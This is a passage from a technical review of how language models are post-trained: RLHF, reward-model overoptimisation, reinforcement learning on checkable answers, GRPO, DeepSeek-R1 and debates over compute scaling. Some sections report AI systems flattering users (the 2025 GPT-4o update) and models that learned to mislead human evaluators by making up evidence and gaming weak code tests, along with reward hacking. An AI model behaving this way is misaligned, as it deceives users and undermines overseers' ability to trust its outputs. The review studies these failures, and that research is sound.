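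The results support this version. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school maths problems, and one of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the best score the researchers could reach was 67.6% after pretraining, compared with 1.1% from random weights. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 625 kilobytes, while the post-trained model gained little from programs larger than about 1.25 kilobytes. The researchers argue that post-training shortens the program needed to reach a good score that pretraining has already made possible.

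This deals with only part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, because a thousand maths problems are a very short program next to terabytes of pretraining text. Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could get from another small model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on the maths problems. Some of that gain may come from the maths training problems in its post-training data. Still, no adaptation of the base model matched the 24-point gain, so it is hard to describe it as only a change of format. Whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds new ability is a separate dispute, with its own experiments.

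None of these studies tested agents. METR did, and found that with a simple program and a day or two of prompting, GPT-4's base model was nearly useless as an agent, and that OpenAI's post-training made it much better. The base model might still have had the ability already, since METR spent little time on prompting and Lin and colleagues showed on chat requests how much a good prompt can help. A long prompt with well-chosen examples of error recovery might have closed much of the gap, or very little of it.

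METR's comparison also cannot separate the effects of human feedback from those of imitation. That would require testing at least three versions of one model in the same agent program: the base model with the best prompt anyone can find, a version fine-tuned only on examples, and that fine-tuned version after RLHF. The InstructGPT researchers compared such versions on written answers, but METR had no version of GPT-4 fine-tuned only on examples to test.

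Evidence also suggests that training a good chat assistant doesn't automatically produce a good agent. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a fully post-trained model that was capable at programming and answering questions but "struggled with agency" and was very sensitive to the agent program around it. The model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took human experts half an hour.

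## What more human feedback buys and where it backfires

A developer whose assistant already follows instructions can try to improve it by collecting more human comparisons or by optimising harder against the existing reward model. Past a certain point, harder optimisation makes the model worse, but it is tempting because it needs only compute, while new comparisons cost money. OpenAI's researchers had seen this decline in their 2020 work on summaries, but nobody had worked out how the turning point depended on the reward model and its data.

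### An artificial judge

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing how good the responses really are at many stages of training, which would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised a policy against each one and scored the results with the gold model.

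They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two curves fit the gold score R, counted from the starting model's average:

best-of-n selection: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a sets how fast the policy improves at first, and b sets how much the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. (This b is unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with 60,000. It still fit, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to all the data afterwards. They didn't test the reinforcement-learning curve this way, and it can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

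The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the true score is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, the peak is at d = 2 and the true score there is 1.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
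| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Six answers provide three quarters of the available gain. With 22,000 answers, the user is no better off than with six, and with 24 million, the entire gain disappears.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the true score is b times that distance. It then falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice.

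### Why the score turns down

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the downturn. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing responses with high scores then yields only half the improvement the scores indicate, because the other half is noise, but it never makes the responses worse.

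One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers, a description of a tornado from a hundred, and a pothole from 30,000. It scored the tornado much higher than the sponge. The gold judge scored the tornado well below the sponge but the pothole slightly above it, so the judge isn't a perfect substitute for a person either.

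### Moving the peak

In reinforcement learning, larger reward models let the policy move further before it got worse, because *b* fell steadily as the reward model grew while *a* stayed almost constant. In the worked best-of-n example, halving *b* doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons for four passes did not improve the gold score, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

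A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the same reward model, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Their formula also gives a reason to collect fresh comparisons. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final score rises by

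b × d × log k

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at a score of 1.36. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the score to 3.24. These scores are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. These assumptions must fail at some point, or a developer could improve a model without limit by splitting the same distance into more rounds.

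Methods that drop the reward model, such as DPO, still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How slowly more comparisons help

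Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Suppose the quality of every possible response is an independent random draw from a bell curve. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and gives no information about the others, so a policy can do no better than find the best of those 2M, which lies about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the average. This result also suggests limiting optimisation so that the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

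Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on its choices. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n selection reached for each number. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels. For the two larger models, √(log M) had a clearer advantage.

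Under both logarithmic rules, each equal improvement takes many more comparisons than the last. After a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons to get the same improvement again under the log M rule, and about 1.2 billion under √(log M). Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would bring only a small further improvement under either rule.

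These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, using comparisons collected in advance. They did not use human judges or reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses each new comparison based on earlier ones may do better.

### More compute, smaller gains

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) asked in *Does RLHF Scale?* whether extra compute improves results in RLHF as it does in pretraining. They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. About 40% of their data was open-ended chat, and the rest was maths and code. Their reward models learned from both preferences and labels marking answers right or wrong, so the study covers more than human approval.

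The first experiment varied how many responses the 9-billion-parameter policy generated for each training prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of maths, science, coding and general knowledge.

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Increasing the number of responses from 4 to 16 added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. The larger reward model with 4 responses beat the smaller one with 16. On a test of general chat, however, using 16 responses made the results clearly worse, and the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suspected that larger reward models were fitting noise in people's preferences.

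More training prompts didn't help much either. With over 200,000 prompts available, the reward rose throughout training, but scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly and then levelled off.

Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. This may be partly because a stronger model has fewer mistakes left to correct. Using a reward model smaller than the policy can't fully explain the drop, because gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

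Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. They based this on how early their curves flattened, without testing what the same compute would have achieved in pretraining. The curves are good evidence that their recipe stopped producing useful gains, but other recipes might continue to improve.

### Better prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance reached the same limit in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then made a little progress beyond it. They added 5 million prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. Scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

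A likely reason is that the reward model overrated many responses to the new prompts. It compared each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which implied that the policy was beating the best available answers on nearly all of them. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that the reward model had wrongly scored highly. Such responses were more common at higher scores.

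So they kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. They also trained on coding first, then added maths, and later everything else. Their larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, improved from 64.4 to 67.6 overall in human evaluation. Gains on automatic tests were smaller, at 1.1 to 1.4 points. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse, so good prompts were scarce even among millions.

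Some of the improvement came from a different kind of reward. Shen and colleagues used programs to check answers where they could, compared other responses with known correct answers, and relied on a learned reward alone for the rest. Performance peaked at about step 2,100 on tasks with a purely learned reward and at about step 2,800 on those with known answers, but kept improving to the end on tasks checked by a program. However, the tasks themselves differed, and code may offer more room for improvement than creative writing under any reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker.

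### Better labels and better questions

Research on reward models also suggests that data quality matters more than volume. Liu and colleagues trained their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million selected preference pairs and tested how much the selection had helped. Adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve their starting model. But an early 8-billion-parameter version, trained on only about 290,000 selected pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

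Filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The benchmarks measure how well a reward model picks the better response, and Liu and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't guarantee a better policy.

A developer can also choose which comparisons to ask for. If a model answers a question about the mood of a text with "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", a labeller's choice between them provides almost no information, whereas a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a system at Google DeepMind to find informative pairs. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then estimate which of two responses a labeller would prefer, and the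 system asks about the pair on which their estimates vary most.

The system updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal, which reinforces the policy's responses slightly more than the comparison alone would.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched ordinary RLHF using 200,000 choices collected in advance. The experiment measured this tenfold saving directly. The larger saving, with 1 million choices matching 1 billion, is a projection from curves fitted to the results. For ordinary RLHF, that projection extends to 5,000 times the largest amount of data used in the experiment.

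The choices also came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and the same model scored the final policies. Real people are less consistent, and this test can't detect responses that score well with the simulator but would annoy a person. The baseline, which collected all the data in advance, was weak too. Collecting data in several rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, did much better, so the saving over current practice would be smaller. Even so, a tenfold saving with the same policy and the same scoring model shows that the flat curves of 2024 came partly from how researchers gathered the data.

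### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more basic objection in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players after learning by playing games and trying to win them. If it were trained with RLHF instead, people would compare pairs of board positions and say which they liked better, a reward model would learn their taste from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would learn to reach positions that people like. Karpathy argues that this would not produce a good player, because a position people like is not necessarily a winning one, and because the program would soon find absurd positions that the reward model happened to score highly.

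He sees the same weakness in language models. The reward is a "vibe check" that predicts what people will like, but the real aim is to solve the user's problem. Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, before the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

Karpathy's statement is wrong as a description of the algorithm, since RLHF uses the same policy gradient as other reinforcement learning. But his main claim is about how much the method can improve a model, and the measurements support much of it. Gao and colleagues found the peak he describes, and ByteDance's learned rewards stopped working after about 2,100 steps.

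But his imaginary Go project collects all its comparisons at the start, which is the weakest form of the method. In 2017, Pong agents trained this way sometimes failed, while continuing feedback worked nearly as well as the true reward on simulated robot tasks. Fresh comparisons and better reward models raise the limit, but none of this work has removed it.

The strength of Karpathy's objection also depends on the task. If a user wants a pleasant poem, a reader's opinion of it is close to the real aim. He accepts that RLHF is useful, partly because picking a good poem is easier than writing one. His argument is strongest where a response can look right but be wrong, as with a proof, a diagnosis or a long program. According to The Decoder, he later became sceptical about reinforcement learning for language models more generally, even after reasoning models had improved.

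### The update that flattered people

Having millions of users can widen the gap between approval and quality. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

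OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in reward weights can be enough to do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings count 0.3 times as much as the main reward, the honest answer wins by 1.06 to 0.97. If they count 0.5 times as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.10. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own. The ratings may also be only part of the cause. OpenAI called its account an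 early assessment and named several other possible contributors, including fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

OpenAI's standard test results looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training, so it was poorly suited to revealing problems with those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

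### Answers that fool the evaluator

A flattering answer is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which people misjudge whether an answer is correct. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried one reward model trained on evaluations of such arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

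They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had 3 minutes for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had 10 minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
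| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before training. In the first row, people's judgments ended up less accurate than a coin toss. With the specific reward model, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before.

The question-answering model learned to pick convenient quotations, make up evidence and argue consistently for a false conclusion. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Both models learned these behaviors because convincing answers earned more reward. Nobody had told either model to mislead anyone, and neither needed to have a grader's approval as a goal.

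The programming result also complicates Karpathy's contrast between approval and real rewards, because a weak test can be as poor a target as a hurried reader's approval. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They had noticed that people checked programs with about two simple tests, and this reward matched human judgements almost as well as one person's judgements matched another's. But the reward was still an automatic check, and the model learned to pass it without solving the problem.

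The time limits affect how widely these results apply. An expert with an afternoon would catch more of the errors, and the models were small even for 2024. But commercial labellers also work under time pressure, and a stronger model can make mistakes that take longer to find.

### Helping the people who judge

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode mostly by changing how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to what its expert testers notice. It also planned to base more of its feedback on users' long-term satisfaction. These measures make OpenAI more likely to catch a flattering model before release, but they help less with answers that mislead the experts as well as users.

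Evaluators need better ways to check those answers. Liu and colleagues measured how much this can add. When labellers saw only a conversation and two responses, their labels raised the average reward-model score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they were also given notes on what a good answer to each request should contain. It reached 74.2 when, in addition, they followed a full procedure that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. The same people labelled similar sets of pairs each time, so most of the difference probably comes from the help they had.

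Reward models have also become much better at ignoring style. In the hardest part of the RM-Bench test, the worse response has the more impressive presentation. A leading open reward model from 2024, with 27 billion parameters, chose the better response only 42.1% of the time, below chance. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model of July 2025 did so 86.5% of the time. However, the test's wrong answers are fixed, and no policy had learned to make them convincing by training against the reward model, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

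## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, from late 2024

A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the answers that people compared. Checking a final answer against the known solution remains equally accurate throughout training, which is the main reason a policy can be optimised much further against a verifiable reward.

A check also caps the reward, which limits the damage from its mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of its attempts and passes by a trick in 1%, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so tricks remain 1 in 21 of the passing attempts, however hard the developer optimises. If a reward model instead scored the trick 3 points above an honest solution, the trick would become as common as the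 honest solution at β = 1 and almost entirely replace it at β = 0.25.

But if the model can't solve the problem honestly, only the trick gets rewarded, so training makes it more common. A faulty check therefore does the most harm on the hardest problems.

Some of these tricks are lucky guesses. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set that included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. A model can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read one trained model's work on the six hardest problems it had solved from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. For two of the six, they found no attempt with correct reasoning. With code, the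 weak point is the tests, as in the earlier experiment where a small model learned to pass two simple tests without solving the problem.

Good checks therefore take work to build. For competitive programming problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and selected those that caught known wrong ones. It left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct. Once built, a check takes little computing power to run. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found that, in small experiments, a learned reward model took up a noticeable part of the training budget, while rule-based rewards took almost none.

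### Learning from a group of attempts

PPO relies on a value model, whose estimates are hard to get right for long reasoning because the policy may write something wrong on one page and retract it on the next. The value model is also usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes it. The policy attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt is judged against the others:

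Ψ = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at one problem and gets 4 right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the four right attempts more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely.

| Right attempts out of 16 | Ψ for each right attempt | Ψ for each wrong attempt |
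|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success or failure among the attempts at a problem has a large effect on training. If all the attempts get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than ordinary RLHF, because an attempt's value depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same prompt.

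Like the simplest policy-gradient update, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same Ψ, including tokens in false starts, and the effect of this averages out only over many repetitions. GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated them.

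In a comparison by Guo and colleagues on competition mathematics, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's main advantage is that it uses fewer computing resources and is easier to run.

### o1 and R1-Zero

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make that reasoning productive. A December version of o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Yet the two models have nearly the same pretraining loss on OpenAI's test.

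OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. It did publish two charts of the model's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that began with an experiment called R1-Zero. The experiment applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to keeping to the format, and did not favor any particular way of reasoning.

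Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, so part of that increase may come from the higher limit.

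Pretraining probably helped the model develop these habits, although Guo and colleagues regard them as something it developed by itself. They acknowledge that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and that this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found reflective behaviour in base models before any reinforcement learning.

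### The stages of R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

| Stage | Training data | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning of the base model | Thousands of solutions by R1-Zero, rewritten to read naturally | Imitation |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Maths, code, science and logic problems | Checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
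| 3. Fine-tuning of the base model again | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Imitation |
| 4. Reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps | Reasoning problems, with general requests in the last 400 steps | Checks and the language reward, with reward models in the last 400 steps |

In the first stage, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. The language reward in the second stage was the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

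For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from the second-stage model and kept only the correct ones. Simple rules couldn't check the answers to some questions, so DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, compared them with reference answers. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

Training used preferences again in the last 400 steps, but most came from a model rather than from people. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. It trained a second reward model to recognise unsafe responses, using 106,000 labelled examples. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer,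 to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety score covered the reasoning as well.

DeepSeek kept training against the preference reward short because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. R1-Zero had trained against checks on its answers for 26 times as many steps. The tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but DeepSeek clearly trusted the checks much more than the preference reward.

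The project took about 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000. These figures exclude pretraining the base model and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

### A curve with a ceiling

By late 2025, companies were spending far more than this on reinforcement learning without a good way to predict what they would get. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve for it. If C is the training compute, R₀ the success rate at the start and R the success rate after training, then

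R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs. B and C_mid describe the run's efficiency.

In an example with invented numbers, a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 2 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours.

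| GPU-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28.0% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.0% |
| 40,000 | 57.6% |
| 80,000 | 59.4% |

Doubling the compute from 10,000 hours adds 12 points. Doubling it from 40,000 adds less than 2.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the unstable beginning, and closely predicted the result at 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully predicted the result at 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of one another.

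This is better evidence than fitting a curve to a finished run, but the predictions extended only two to three times beyond the data. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. AIME scores generally rose with the success rate on these held-out problems, but with small batches they stopped improving early while that rate was still rising.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer attempts and a bigger model also raised it, and the bigger model passed the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better at first ended up lower, so a developer who compares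 recipes only on short runs may choose the wrong one.

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek could have increased it about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase would have raised total compute for the two by only a third, while a second tenfold increase would have multiplied that total by about 3.5. Companies took advantage of this low starting point. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

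### Ord's case that the cheap growth was ending

In October 2025 Toby Ord argued that this growth had produced smaller gains than people thought and would soon become very expensive. He begins with OpenAI's two o1 charts.

Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its AIME accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. In a later OpenAI chart that covers this range, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold from early o1 training to o3.

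This gives Ord's rule that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about a threefold increase in inference, the compute used to run the finished model. (Half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale is a factor of √10, or about 3.2.) The rule fits comparisons in which o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. On two other tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but Ord had to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, so that comparison adds little support.

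Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that such a step improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more inference. Under Ord's rule, the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

Such poor returns were tolerable while reinforcement learning was a tiny expense. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total training cost. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close. He expected perhaps one more cheap jump. After that, progress from compute would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the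 model.

One part of Ord's explanation doesn't work as stated. He linked the poor scaling to how little information reinforcement learning gets from each unit of compute, compared with predicting the next token. As a reader pointed out, a constant disadvantage would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without making it flatter. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training.

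Another reader objected that the trade between training and inference holds only where both still help. Every model reaches a point where more thinking stops improving its answers, and reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. If Ord's exchange rate held everywhere, the purely pretrained version of Grok 4 could match the finished one by thinking 100 times longer, which is hard to believe. Ord agreed that the training makes longer reasoning productive and said most of its benefit came from this, but he pointed out that users still have to pay for the longer reasoning. The two disagreed mainly about whether users would pay. The reader expected people to pay much more for models that could do longer and more valuable tasks, while Ord doubted that someone paying $1 a day would ever pay $1,000.

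The curve from Khatri and colleagues is another reason not to treat Ord's rule as a law. With B = 2, close to the value in one of their fits, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only 4 times the compute. This shows how much the slope depends on the recipe and the part of the curve measured, although the result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's charts, which cover other models and problems. The curve also eventually flattens, which supports Ord's pessimism about any single run.

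A year later, Ord looks right about how much compute further scaling would take. If post-training and reinforcement learning take 55% of the leading companies' compute, as SemiAnalysis estimates for late 2026, another tenfold increase in that compute would make the companies' total about six times as large. But Ord had also assumed that pretraining had stalled, whereas the loss of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell quickly in 2026. He expected progress to slow down, though he didn't consider this his main claim. Instead, OpenAI's models made breakthroughs in mathematics, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

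METR did not attribute that speed-up to more compute, so Ord could still be right about his narrower claim that extra compute would contribute less to progress. The exchange rate of 10 to 3 is harder to check because companies rarely publish how much reinforcement learning they used for each model.

### New ability or better aim?

Ord took it for granted that the training makes models better at solving problems. Yue and colleagues asked whether it lets them solve any problems they couldn't solve before. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and gets c right, the estimate is

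pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts from the n − c wrong ones) / (ways to choose k attempts from all n)

If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 20%. For pass@3, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three attempts include only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Averaged over many problems, pass@1 measures a model's accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k for a large k measures the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Training can raise the first while lowering the second. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve each in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second.

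| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 30% |
| pass@8 | 34% | 50% |
| pass@32 | 81% | 50% |
| pass@128 | 99.9% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing with several families of models, in maths, programming and problems with images. One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model through GRPO training on difficult maths. These are its scores, in per cent, on problems it had not trained on:

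| Training steps | pass@1, Omni-MATH | pass@256, Omni-MATH | pass@1, MATH500 | pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
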